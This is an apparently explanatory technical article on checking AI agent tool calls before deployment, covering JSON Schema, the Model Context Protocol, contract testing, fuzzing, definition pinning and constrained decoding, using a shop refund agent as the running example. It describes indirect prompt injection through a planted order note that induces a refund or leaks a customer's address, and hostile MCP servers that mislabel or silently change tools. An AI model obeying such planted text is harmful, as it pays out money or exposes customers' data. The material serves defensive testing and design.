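# Validating tool schemas and red-teaming AI agents before deployment

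## What a tool call is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, which are ordinary software such as a database search or a payment function. The model itself only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a structured request, called a tool call. Other software reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then continues. An agent can issue a refund or delete a file this way, so a mistake can lose money or data.

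Before releasing an agent, developers have two main ways to find out whether it will use its tools properly. They can check its calls against written rules, starting with a schema, which formally describes what a well-formed request contains. They can also attack the agent in a controlled setting and record what it does, which security engineers call red-teaming.

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Shop policy lets the agent refund only the signed-in customer's orders, and never more than that customer paid. A staff member must approve any refund above 200 dollars. A customer signs in and writes that a lamp in order 1042 arrived broken. The lamp cost 40 dollars and the whole order cost 520, so the agent should refund 40 dollars.

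### From the complaint to the refund

Between the customer's message and the refund sits the harness, the software around the model that shows it the tools and runs what it asks for. A typical run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, together with definitions of the three tools.
2. The model answers with a call to `look_up_order` for order 1042.
3. The harness parses the call (turns the text into separate fields), checks it and decides whether to run it.
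4. The tool runs and returns the order record, with its items, prices and notes.
5. The harness adds the record to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another call, here to `issue_refund`, or a reply to the customer.

The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this sequence for Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same one for OpenAI's models.

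The model only proposes a call in these steps, and other software executes or rejects it. Aalto University's course text *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* describes this separation as one of the main safeguards in tool-using systems. The protection it gives depends on what the harness does at step 3. OpenAI's sample code parses the model's arguments and passes them straight to the function. This is harmless in the sample, where the function returns a horoscope, but the same code in a payment system would make whatever payment the model specified.

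For some tools, the developer cannot check the call at that point. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives notice of these calls only after they have finished. The model still only proposes the call, and Anthropic's software determines whether it runs.

The model's input also grows during a run. Each pass through the loop resends the conversation with the latest tool result added, so the model then reads whatever the tool returned, including any text that strangers wrote. Tool definitions reach the model as text too. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation. A vague tool description can lead the model to pick the wrong tool or guess at an argument.

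### JSON, JSON Schema and MCP

Models write most tool calls in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines four simple types of value: strings of text, numbers, booleans (true or false) and null. Two further types hold other values: arrays, which are ordered lists, and objects, which pair names with values. Quotation marks make a value a string, so 40 is a number but "40" is a string. The standard doesn't strictly forbid an object from containing the same name twice, such as two amounts, but Bray warns that software receiving such an object may behave unpredictably. Many programs keep only the last value. If a checker and a payment service read the call differently, the checker could approve one amount and the service could pay another.

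JSON Schema is a language, itself written in JSON, for stating which fields a piece of JSON may or must have and what values they may hold. A program called a validator takes a schema and an input, and accepts or rejects the input. A definition of the refund tool, with its schema, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order to the customer.",
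  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "US dollars" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

And this call satisfies it:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 40 }
}
```

A validator uses only the schema and the call. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, forbids validation keywords from accepting or rejecting an input based on anything else. This keeps validation quick and repeatable, but it also means that a validator cannot look up who owns order 1042. JSON Schema's introductory guide, *What is a schema?*, says that software handling complex data will probably need to validate in two phases, one for structure and one for meaning, and that developers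 will probably write the second in a general-purpose programming language.

The definition above follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered it as a replacement for the custom connections developers had to build for each data source. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, a program called a server offers the tools, and the AI application runs a client that connects to it. The client sends a `tools/list` request to fetch the tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to use a tool. The shop could put its order system behind one server and its email behind another, and the harness would combine the tools from both into a single list for the model.

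Developers can give an agent a command line instead of MCP tools. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that MCP lost some of its appeal once it became clear that an agent with a command line could do most of the same work more flexibly. He has since come back to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control. The schema for a command-line tool typically has one string field that can hold any command, so a validator has almost nothing to check, whereas the schema for `issue_refund` has two fields with narrow meanings.

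### Four bad refunds

Suppose that the shop has three checks in place. A validator applies the schema above. Code inside the refund tool confirms that the order belongs to the signed-in customer and that the refund does not exceed what the customer paid. Staff approve anything above 200 dollars. Four bad calls fare as follows:

| Failure | Order and amount | Schema | Rules in code | Staff approval |
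|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | 1042, "forty" | Rejects | Not reached | Not reached |
| Valid but wrong | 1042, 400 | Accepts | Accept | Holds it for a person |
| Unauthorised | 1043, 40 | Accepts | Reject | Not reached |
| Induced by planted text | 1042, 180 | Accepts | Accept | Not required |

**Malformed calls** are easy to catch. If a call has a word in place of a number, it parses as JSON but breaks the schema, so the validator can reject it before it reaches the payment system. The harness can then return the error to the model so it can try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. OpenAI's strict mode is designed to prevent the error by making calls conform to the schema as the model generates them.

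**Valid but wrong.** A refund of 400 instead of 40 still fits the schema. It is also within the order's refund limit, since the customer paid 520. A refund that large needs approval, and a member of staff who reads the complaint will probably notice the mistake, but a refund of 140 instead of 40 would go through without approval. If the lamp had been the whole order, the cap on refunds would have stopped both, so the same mistake can breach policy on one order and not on another. Setting a `maximum` of 200 in the schema would block the 400, but it would also block any other refund above 200 that staff might have good reason to approve.

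None of the automatic checks uses the lamp's price of 40 dollars. A different tool could have the model identify the broken item and let code look up the price. The model could still pick the wrong item. Developers learn how often that happens by running the agent on test cases with known answers and checking which refunds actually went out.

**Unauthorised.** Order 1043 belongs to another customer, but its number is still a valid string. The refund tool therefore has to look up the order's owner and compare it with the signed-in customer. It must take the customer's identity from the login, because anybody can type a name into a chat. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification describes identifiers such as a shopping basket's number as "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that they are allowed to use the identifier. OpenAI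 suggests a simpler defence for cases where the customer has already chosen an order from a menu. The application's code can supply the order number, so the model doesn't have to provide it and can't name another customer's order.

Passing the right identity to a tool takes some work. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that the protocol's authorisation still assumes a person will approve access in a browser, but callers are increasingly agents acting for a user who is not present.

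The cap on refunds also depends on earlier refunds. If an agent issues three refunds of 180 dollars on one order, each is under the approval threshold, but the third brings the total to 540 dollars, more than the customer paid. The tool can detect this only if it keeps a running total for the order. It has to do this itself because, under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server processes each request independently and infers nothing from earlier ones.

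**Induced by planted text.** Many order systems have a free-text note that the customer, a gift sender or an outside seller can fill in. When `look_up_order` returns the record, the note enters the conversation, and the model may follow any instruction in it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the table, it leads to a 180-dollar refund on the customer's own order. The values have the right types, and the amount is below both what the customer paid and the approval threshold.

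A call is induced if planted text caused it, whereas malformed, wrong and unauthorised describe the call itself. Nothing in the call records that it was induced. Planted text can produce any sort of call, including a refund on somebody else's order. The ownership rule would stop that refund, but nobody would learn about the planted text.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but how much this helps depends largely on which human is asked. If the customer wrote the note, asking the customer to confirm the refund protects nobody. If a stranger wrote it to make the agent email them the customer's home address, a confirmation prompt showing the recipient could well lead the customer to stop the email. Restricting `send_email` to the address on file would also stop it, even if nobody had noticed the note.

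Making one of these checks stricter will not let it catch the problems the others catch, because each uses different information. The validator uses the call, the code uses the shop's records, and the member of staff uses the complaint. Recognising the induced refund would require knowing who asked for it.

### Red-teaming, and what counts as "before deployment"

In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers. For the refund agent, they might fill a copy of the order system with planted notes, sign in as honest and dishonest customers, and run the agent with the tools and permissions it will have after release. Then they would check the refund ledger and the outgoing mail. The agent's closing message is weak evidence, since it can be polite and correct even when the ledger shows a refund the customer wasn't owed. Ordinary tests use complaints the shop expects, so an agent can pass all of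 them and still obey the first planted note it reads.

Work before deployment begins with design, when developers decide which tools exist and what arguments they take. Aalto University's course text suggests asking at this point whether a tool exposes only the authority that the application is meant to grant. Removing the order number from `issue_refund` is one way to limit that authority. Automated tests then run throughout development, whenever somebody edits a prompt or a tool. The red-team exercise comes once the developers have put the whole agent together, while they can still hold back the release.

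An agent needs to be tested again after any change made after release, whether that is a new model, a reworded description or a wider permission. Some changes come from outside the shop. The Model Context Protocol specification allows an MCP server to change its list of tools over time, and once the harness fetches the new definitions, they become part of the model's input. The shop's agent can then behave differently even though nobody at the shop has changed it.

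## Checking the tool definition before any model uses it

The two-field schema for `issue_refund` accepts a refund of minus 40 dollars, an order number of "the lamp one" and any extra fields a model adds. Developers can find these gaps before any model uses the tool, using only the definition, the code behind it and some test inputs. They need to check whether the schema is valid JSON Schema, whether it states what the tool needs, and whether the code accepts and rejects the same calls as the schema.

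### Building the refund schema

An empty JSON Schema accepts every input, and each keyword a developer adds rules out some inputs. The table adds keywords to the refund tool's schema one at a time, and each row shows arguments that the schema accepted before it had that keyword.

| Keyword | Rule | Arguments it now rejects |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `order_id` is a string, `amount` a number | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": "forty"}` |
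| `required` | Both fields must be present | `{"order_id": "1042"}` |
| `exclusiveMinimum`, `maximum` | `amount` is above 0 and at most 5,000 | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": -40}` |
| `pattern` | `order_id` is four to eight digits | `{"order_id": "order 1042", "amount": 40}` |
| `enum` | `reason` is one of four codes | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "reason": "upset"}` |
| `additionalProperties` | No undeclared fields | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "reason": "damaged", "currency": "EUR"}` |
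| `if` / `then` | Damage claims must name the item | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "reason": "damaged"}` |
| `oneOf` | Either `amount` or `full_refund`, not both | `{"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "full_refund": true, "reason": "damaged", "item_id": "7"}` |

The finished input schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,8}$" },
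    "amount": {
      "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000,
      "description": "US dollars"
    },
    "full_refund": { "const": true },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item", "other"] },
    "item_id": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if": { "properties": { "reason": { "const": "damaged" } } },
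  "then": { "required": ["item_id"] },
  "oneOf": [
    { "required": ["amount"] },
    { "required": ["full_refund"] }
  ]
}
```

Several of these keywords are easy to misuse. A field under `properties` is optional unless `required` lists it. A `pattern` can match anywhere in a string, so without `^` and `$` to tie it to the start and end, "order 1042" would pass. The `if` test also succeeds when `reason` is missing, which is harmless here only because `required` includes `reason`. `oneOf` requires exactly one match. With `anyOf` instead, the schema would accept a call asking for both 40 dollars and a full refund, leaving it unclear which to issue.

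The first five versions accepted the `currency` call because `properties` constrains only the fields it names. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the schema `{ "type": "object" }` accepts an object with any fields. This default suits data formats that grow over time, since a sender can add a field without breaking receivers that use the old schema. In a tool call, it can hide a mistake, such as a call for 40 euros that makes the tool pay 40 dollars without an error. If the refund code passes all its arguments to a payment library, an undeclared field could also change how the payment works.

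Setting `additionalProperties` to false makes the validator reject any field missing from the `properties` list beside it. The validator will therefore reject `amount` if a developer declares it only inside a `oneOf` branch. To avoid this, the schema above declares all five fields at the top and uses the branches only to specify which are required.

The finished schema still accepts a $400 refund for the lamp, but it requires the model to name the broken item, so the tool's code can check the price.

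### Schemas that are legal but wrong

JSON Schema has a schema for schemas, called a meta-schema, and a validator can check a tool's schema against it. This catches `"type": "money"`, which isn't a JSON type, and `"required": "amount"`, which should be a list. It doesn't catch `"minimun": 0`, because validators ignore keywords they don't recognise, so the misspelt bound has no effect. A misspelling can also make a schema impossible to satisfy, as when `required` lists "ammount" but the schema declares `amount` and forbids undeclared fields.

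A simple defence is to store example calls beside the schema and run them whenever it changes. The eight rejected calls in the table and a correct refund for the lamp would make a reasonable first set.

JSON Schema also comes in versions, called dialects, and the same schema can mean different things in different dialects. The `$ref` keyword points to a definition elsewhere so that several fields can share it. In draft-07, an older dialect, validators ignore anything written next to a `$ref`, so a `maximum` there has no effect, but it works normally in the 2020-12 dialect. The `format` keyword can also mislead, because 2020-12 validators by default treat `"format": "email"` as a note and don't check the address.

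Linters, programs that search source files for known mistakes, can catch some of what the meta-schema misses. Rule *MCP-006* in agent-sh's linter for agent configurations gives, as an invalid example, a file-reading tool with an `unsafeHint` annotation, which MCP doesn't define. A developer may think such a field protects something, but no client will act on it. Tool names are worth linting too. MCP recommends that names be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so the harness has to check the combined list and add a prefix where names clash.

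### What the July 2026 revision of MCP requires

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) settles several of these matters. An input schema must be a JSON object with `"type": "object"` at its root, since a tool's arguments always form an object. If the schema doesn't declare a dialect, it defaults to JSON Schema 2020-12. Every client and server must support 2020-12 and return an error for any dialect it can't handle.

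The revision also lets servers use any 2020-12 keyword. *SEP-2106* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), the proposal behind the change, explains that the protocol had formally allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the root of an input schema. Individual fields could already include bounds, patterns and enumerations, but the root could not include the `if` and `oneOf` rules in the refund schema.

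McBride and Hungerford warn that clients written for earlier revisions may fail to process the new keywords. Systems that force a model's output to fit a schema support only some of these keywords. A developer who relies on `oneOf` should test it with the client and model that will be used. The server must still validate all inputs.

A wider schema language gives a hostile server more ways to attack. A `$ref` can hold a web address, and a client that fetches every such address could request pages inside its own company's network on the server's behalf. Clients must therefore not fetch these addresses automatically. They may offer fetching as an option that is off by default, and should then restrict it to approved hosts or at least block private network addresses. If a reference stays unresolved, the client should reject the schema rather than accept any value for the missing part. Deeply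 nested combinations of `oneOf` and similar keywords can also take a very long time to validate, so the specification recommends limiting depth, the number of subschemas or validation time.

One bad tool definition can break the other tools on a server. McBride and Hungerford cite a bug in FastMCP, a popular Python library for MCP, in which schemas that used `$ref` without `"type": "object"` broke every tool on the server. Under the specification, clients that connect over HTTP are now supposed to handle one class of invalid definition by dropping the tool, logging a warning and keeping the rest. That policy seems sensible for any invalid schema.

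Tools may also declare an output schema, which can now describe any JSON value, not just an object. The server must return structured results that match the schema, and the client should check them. For `issue_refund`, the output could include a refund number and the amount paid, which a test can compare with the ledger. An output schema does little to stop planted text, because a note containing instructions still counts as a valid string.

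### Annotations are claims by the server

An MCP tool definition can carry annotations describing how the tool behaves. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations, a client should assume by default that an unannotated tool changes things, possibly destructively, is unsafe to call again with the same arguments, and reaches the outside world.

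Clients use the hints mainly to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a tool marked read-only without asking, and retry one marked safe to repeat after a network failure. If a server wrongly marks `issue_refund` as safe to repeat, the client could retry after a lost reply and issue the refund twice.

A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete files with it. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, co-creator of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for MCP's C# library, states more bluntly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

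According to the blog post, most clients treat all installed servers as equally trusted. It recommends that developers rely on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions for real guarantees. Developers can also test the hints on their own servers by calling `look_up_order` and confirming that the database hasn't changed, or by sending a supposedly repeatable call twice and confirming that the second one had no further effect.

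### Comparing the schema with the code

A schema can be valid and sensible but still describe the tool incorrectly. Many frameworks generate the schema from a function's declared argument types, so it omits any rule the programmer wrote inside the function. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) lists a mismatch between the schema and its function among the typical ways MCP servers fail once a real client connects. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which classifies bugs from MCP projects, traces a group of faults to mismatched schema definitions and faulty schema generation.

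A contract test checks for such disagreements by treating the published definition as an agreement between the tool and its callers. For the refund tool, a tester would start a copy of the order system containing known orders, fetch the definition through `tools/list` as the agent would, and generate valid and invalid arguments from the schema. The test sends these arguments directly to the server, bypassing the harness's validator, and then inspects both the response and the ledger.

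If the tool refuses a call that the schema accepts, a model that follows the definition will get errors it couldn't have predicted. Some refusals are legitimate, such as when the order doesn't exist. The test system therefore needs real orders, because with random order numbers nearly every call would fail for that reason alone. If the tool runs a call that the schema forbids, only the harness's validator can prevent a malformed call from causing a payment, and another client may not have a validator.

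Random inputs rarely hit a rule's exact limits, where programmers often make mistakes, so testers add boundary values by hand. For `amount` these are 0, 0.01, 5,000 and 5,000.01, and for `order_id` they are numbers with three, four, eight and nine digits. If the schema requires an amount greater than zero but the code accepts zero or more, only a refund of exactly 0 dollars will reveal the mismatch. An amount of 40.005 satisfies the schema, but the payment code might round it either way or crash. Using a whole number of cents for the field would prevent this.

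The ledger matters because a tool's reply can be wrong. *Real Faults* includes five issues in which a tool logged an operation as successful without producing the intended effect. Some faults appear only after several calls. A test that makes only one refund can't show whether the tool refuses a third 180-dollar refund on a 520-dollar order.

### Fuzzing tools and their documentation

Fuzzing means sending software large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Ordinary fuzzing finds inputs that crash an agent tool's code, but many of them are strings no model would write. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known fuzzer on an agent tool for several hours, and it produced no realistic inputs. Their own system looks for ordinary user requests that cause an agent to make errors because the tool's documentation is incomplete or wrong.

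To find crashes, ToolFuzz first observes how the tool's code handles its input, for instance whether it expects a certain prefix, and generates arguments of that form until some cause an error. It then prompts a language model to call the tool with those arguments, given the documentation. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz discards the arguments as misuse that the documentation already rules out. Otherwise, a model writes a user request that would lead to the arguments, and ToolFuzz gives the request to a working agent to see whether the tool fails in practice. In the paper's running example, a map search rejects queries of 100 characters or more, but its documentation doesn't mention a limit, so a request with a long list of addresses crashes it.

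Wrong answers are harder to detect because there are no reference answers to check them against. ToolFuzz sends the agent several versions of one request, such as a grocery store near San Jose and a supermarket near "SJ USA". It compares the arguments the agent passes to the tool, then the results. Finally, a language model compares the agent's answer with an expected answer, which it obtains by majority vote over several attempts. ToolFuzz reports a fault only if all three checks fail.

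Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools of their own, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. As baselines, they asked a language model to invent requests that would break each tool, with or without the tool's source code. ToolFuzz found about as many distinct crash errors as the baselines, with far fewer requests. It found 41 with 3,297 requests, while the baselines found 38 with 28,824 and 42 with 20,440.

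ToolFuzz did much better on wrong answers. It flagged 1,156 requests, and manual inspection confirmed 622 of them, compared with 11 and 15 for the baselines. The other 46% were false alarms, so whoever acts on the reports has a lot to read through. The 622 confirmed requests come from fewer than 622 defects, since one vague description can cause wrong answers to many requests.

Repairing the documentation helped the agents. The researchers had a language model rewrite the descriptions, with or without the failures that ToolFuzz had found, and measured how many tasks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini then completed:

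| Tools | Original description | Rewritten without the failures | Rewritten with the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.53% | 25.38% | 30.42% |
| File management | 22.22% | 30.06% | 33.35% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.75% |

Most of the gain for the file-management tools came from rewriting alone, without using test results. Using the test failures helped more with the terminal. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so the four-point difference between its last two columns is about two tasks.

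Newer work fuzzes MCP servers themselves, mostly for security flaws. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes Corvus, a scanner for servers on the public internet. Corvus sends malformed protocol messages and records a finding if the server replies with internal file paths or program traces instead of a standard error code. If a tool accepts a web address, Corvus supplies internal addresses to see whether the server will fetch them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) mentions another auditing kit, mcp-sec-audit, which inspects a server's source code and fuzzes the server in a sandbox. *MCPGuard* (2026) looks for departures from the protocol in the shared libraries that developers use to build clients and servers, because one error in a library could affect every product that uses it.

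These scanners check how a server handles malformed messages, but a server can handle them all correctly and still have a tool description that misleads agents. ToolFuzz looks for such descriptions. It found that LangChain's tool for PubMed, a database of medical research, led agents to search for papers by title when the user asked for papers from 2020. The tool could search by date, but its documentation didn't give the syntax.

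### How good are published definitions?

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. In software engineering, a "smell" is a sign of poor quality that may or may not cause an error. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

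By this measure, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. The most common was failing to state the tool's limitations (89.8%), and 84.3% of descriptions explained their parameters poorly. Servers from companies such as PayPal and GitHub did not score better than those from volunteers by a statistically significant margin. One of PayPal's descriptions reads, in full, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

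The headline figure partly reflects a demanding rubric, which marks down descriptions that lack examples or have fewer than three or four sentences. In the researchers' experiments, removing the examples did no statistically detectable harm. A more worrying finding is that 56% of tools had descriptions that didn't make clear what the tool does.

Hasan and colleagues then had a model rewrite the tool descriptions for MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks, and tested four models with the new text. Success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps per task rose by a median of 67.46%. Of 24 combinations of model and subject area, 13 improved and four got worse. In the best case, a Qwen model's success rate on finance tasks rose from 40% to 72.5%, while GLM-4.5's success rate on web search fell by nine points.

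For three of the four models, the researchers took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original publication, and their own runs used a different web-search server. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next. Its success rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21%, a gain close to the overall median, and its average number of steps fell from 9.46 to 6.97. The gain in success therefore seems fairly reliable, but the increase in steps for the other models may partly reflect the borrowed baselines. Qwen3-Next also received shortened descriptions to fit its smaller context window, which may explain why it took fewer steps.

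In the study's opening example, the description of a share-price tool calls for either a `period` or "start and end", but the schema doesn't define a start or end argument. Agents that needed a few weeks of prices requested years. A version with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments and a stated date format fixed the problem. Schema validation couldn't have caught the excessive requests because they were valid calls.

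*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) labels smells on a far larger scale, across more than 10,000 servers, and alters descriptions to measure how the tools' use changes. Both studies support treating a description as part of the program, because a description that reads better to a person may still lower performance on some tasks.

### Pinning definitions so that changes don't slip through

These checks apply to the definition as it stood on the day of the test, and an MCP server's definitions can change later. A server that supports change notices should send one when that happens, but only to clients that have subscribed.

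The usual remedy is pinning, in which the developer stores the approved definition together with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each time the harness fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If the two differ, it withholds the tool until somebody has reviewed the change and rerun the tests. Continuing with the old definition is risky because the server may already be running new code.

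Corvus uses a version of this check to catch servers that change their tools without notice. It fetches the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, then fetches the list again and compares each tool's name and schema hash. This catches a server that changes its tools quickly but misses one that waits until the next day. It also misses changes to a tool's main description. If the refund tool's description changed from "Refund all or part of one order" to "Refund an order whenever a customer is unhappy", the name and schema hash would stay the same, but the agent might start paying out far more often. A pin should cover the whole definition, including the description, both schemas and the annotations.

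Two JSON objects with the same fields in a different order mean the same thing but produce different hashes, so the harness should put definitions into a standard form before hashing them. The July 2026 revision helps by recommending that servers list their tools in a consistent order. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says that tool lists now state how long a client may reuse them. The revision also forbids servers from varying their lists between connections or as a side effect of other requests. Servers may still show different tools to callers with different permissions, so developers should record the pin using the same kind of credentials the agent will have once deployed.

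A hash can't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. If a supplier's payment service started treating `amount` as cents, the customer with the broken lamp would receive 40 cents, and every hash would still match. Developers can also pin the software version on servers they run themselves. On somebody else's server, they have to keep running the contract tests with a test account after release and check how much money actually moved.

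## Forcing calls to fit the schema as the model writes them

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes a call. At each step, software removes every option that would break the schema, so the model can't write a refund of "forty" dollars where the schema requires a number. A validator can reject that call only after the model has written it, and the harness then has to ask the model to try again. Anthropic and OpenAI offer constrained decoding as a strict mode for tools, and open-source engines do the same for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

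### How the mask works

A language model writes in tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token according to them. Constrained decoding steps in between the scoring and the picking. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the standard method, which runs like this:

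1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may follow which.
2. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of the current position in the grammar.
3. At each step, the engine works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The software scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, then picks a token.
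5. The parser moves past that token, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model has just written `"amount":` in a refund call. The schema requires a number there, so the engine allows digits and blocks the quotation mark that would start a string such as `"forty"`.

Some tokens are harder to judge, such as one made of two closing braces, which ends both an inner object and the object around it (Cao, Ma and colleagues, *DConstrain*, 2026). The engine can allow this token only if the outer object already has all its required fields, so the parser has to track how deeply the objects nest and which fields the model has written. Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step would be slow, so an engine called XGrammar sorts tokens in advance into those that are always legal at a given position, those that never are, and a small group whose legality depends on context. It checks only the last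 group while the model writes.

Agents made preparing the grammars slow, because each request can come with a different set of tools. XGrammar needed more than a second to compile the grammars for a set of function-calling conversations. Its successor, XGrammar-2, took about 10 milliseconds, partly because it reuses pieces of grammar that different tools share. The slowdown while the model writes is modest too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, predicted that constrained JSON would at least halve a server's output, but measured losses of 5% to 21%.

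XGrammar-2 can also let the model write ordinary text until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The engine then applies that tool's grammar until the call ends. This means the model can still answer the customer without calling a tool.

### What the mask does to the model's choices

If p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, and Z is the total probability it gave to all the allowed tokens, then each allowed token's new probability is

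p′(t) = p(t) / Z

and every other token gets zero.

Suppose a customer complains about a broken lamp without giving an order number. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to asking for the number, 0.3 to calling `look_up_order` and 0.1 to calling `issue_refund`. For simplicity, this example treats each option as a single token. If the grammar allows only tool names, Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The probability of calling `look_up_order` becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and that of calling `issue_refund` becomes 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

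The lookup is still three times as likely as the refund, but the model can no longer output its question, so the chance of an attempted refund rises from 10% to 25%. Developers can avoid this by adding "no tool" to the allowed answers, or by applying the constraint only once the model has begun a call.

Masking one token at a time can also commit the model to a value to which it gave a very low probability. The refund schema accepts four reasons, including `damaged` and `late`. Suppose a parcel arrived late and the model writes the reason letter by letter. It gives "d" a probability of 0.7, because its most likely word is "delayed", and "l" a probability of 0.3, for "late". The mask allows both letters because each starts an accepted reason. But after "d" it allows only "amaged", even if the model gave that continuation a probability of 0.01, so the agent will report damage 70% of the time.

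Choosing among complete legal values would give a very different result. "Damaged" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and "late" has 0.3, so the agent would pick "late" about 98% of the time. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) cites several methods that correct this distortion, the first from 2024.

### What strict mode promises

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that, for a tool marked `strict: true`, the input will follow the tool's schema and the tool name will be one that exists. For example, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers will receive 2, never "2" or "two". A tool that pays out money still needs its calls validated, because strict mode covers only part of JSON Schema, even though the page says there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls."

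When Anthropic launched the feature in late 2025, it did not support numeric bounds, string length limits or recursive schemas, which refer back to themselves. Without numeric bounds, the grammar would accept a refund of minus 40 dollars. Anthropic's flight-search example limits passenger numbers by listing 1 to 10 as an `enum`. Listing every refund amount up to 5,000 dollars, to the cent, would take half a million entries, so a validator still has to enforce that bound.

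The schema that constrains the model can also differ from the one the developer wrote. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which covers JSON replies rather than tool calls, the company's Python library transforms the schema before sending it and validates the reply afterwards. The Java library rejects unsupported keywords but doesn't check keyword values, so an unsupported `format` value can pass locally and then cause an error at the service.

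When OpenAI's strict mode launched in 2024, every object had to forbid undeclared fields and require all its declared ones. Developers made a field optional by allowing it to be null, whereas Anthropic's weather example leaves `unit` out of the required list. The refund schema, which takes either `amount` or `full_refund`, would have needed rewriting for OpenAI so that the unused field was null.

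Both companies have warned that a refusal may not match the schema. A call can also stop halfway because the model reaches its output limit, and the incomplete call isn't valid JSON even if the schema allowed every token in it. The harness should therefore check why the model stopped before parsing the output.

Open-source engines also don't support every schema. Cao and colleagues tried to compile the schemas in JSONSchemaBench, a large and varied collection. With one of their two models, 13.7% of the schemas needed features that their compiler didn't support, such as the exclusive choice in `oneOf`, and another 4.8% exceeded its resource limits. On a hard subset taken from GitHub, declared support covers 69% of schemas for XGrammar and 60% for Guidance, a rival engine.

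The refund schema uses `oneOf`, so one of these gaps could easily affect it. If the engine refuses to compile the schema, the developer at least finds out, but if it ignores the keyword, the model can ask for 40 dollars and a full refund in the same call. Developers who run their own engine can check for this by running the bad example calls they already keep beside the schema through the compiled grammar.

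Some compilers also require fields to appear in one fixed order. To accept them in any order, a parser must track which fields have already appeared, and k fields have 2^k possible combinations. That is 32 for the refund tool's five fields and over a million for a tool with 20.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect on two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On 2,495 function-calling cases, DiffusionGemma's accuracy rose from 37.27% with a fixed order to 81.56% when any order was allowed, and LLaDA2.2's rose from 72.71% to 81.60%. Changing the order in the prompt made almost no difference to unconstrained output, so most of the loss came from the grammar. The study didn't test ordinary left-to-right models.

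Calls still need validation after strict decoding to check that they are complete and enforce any bounds and cross-field rules the grammar omits. The server can do this validation, which also protects the tool from callers that don't use strict mode. The shop also still needs its checks on ownership, refund caps and approval.

### Validity rises more than correctness

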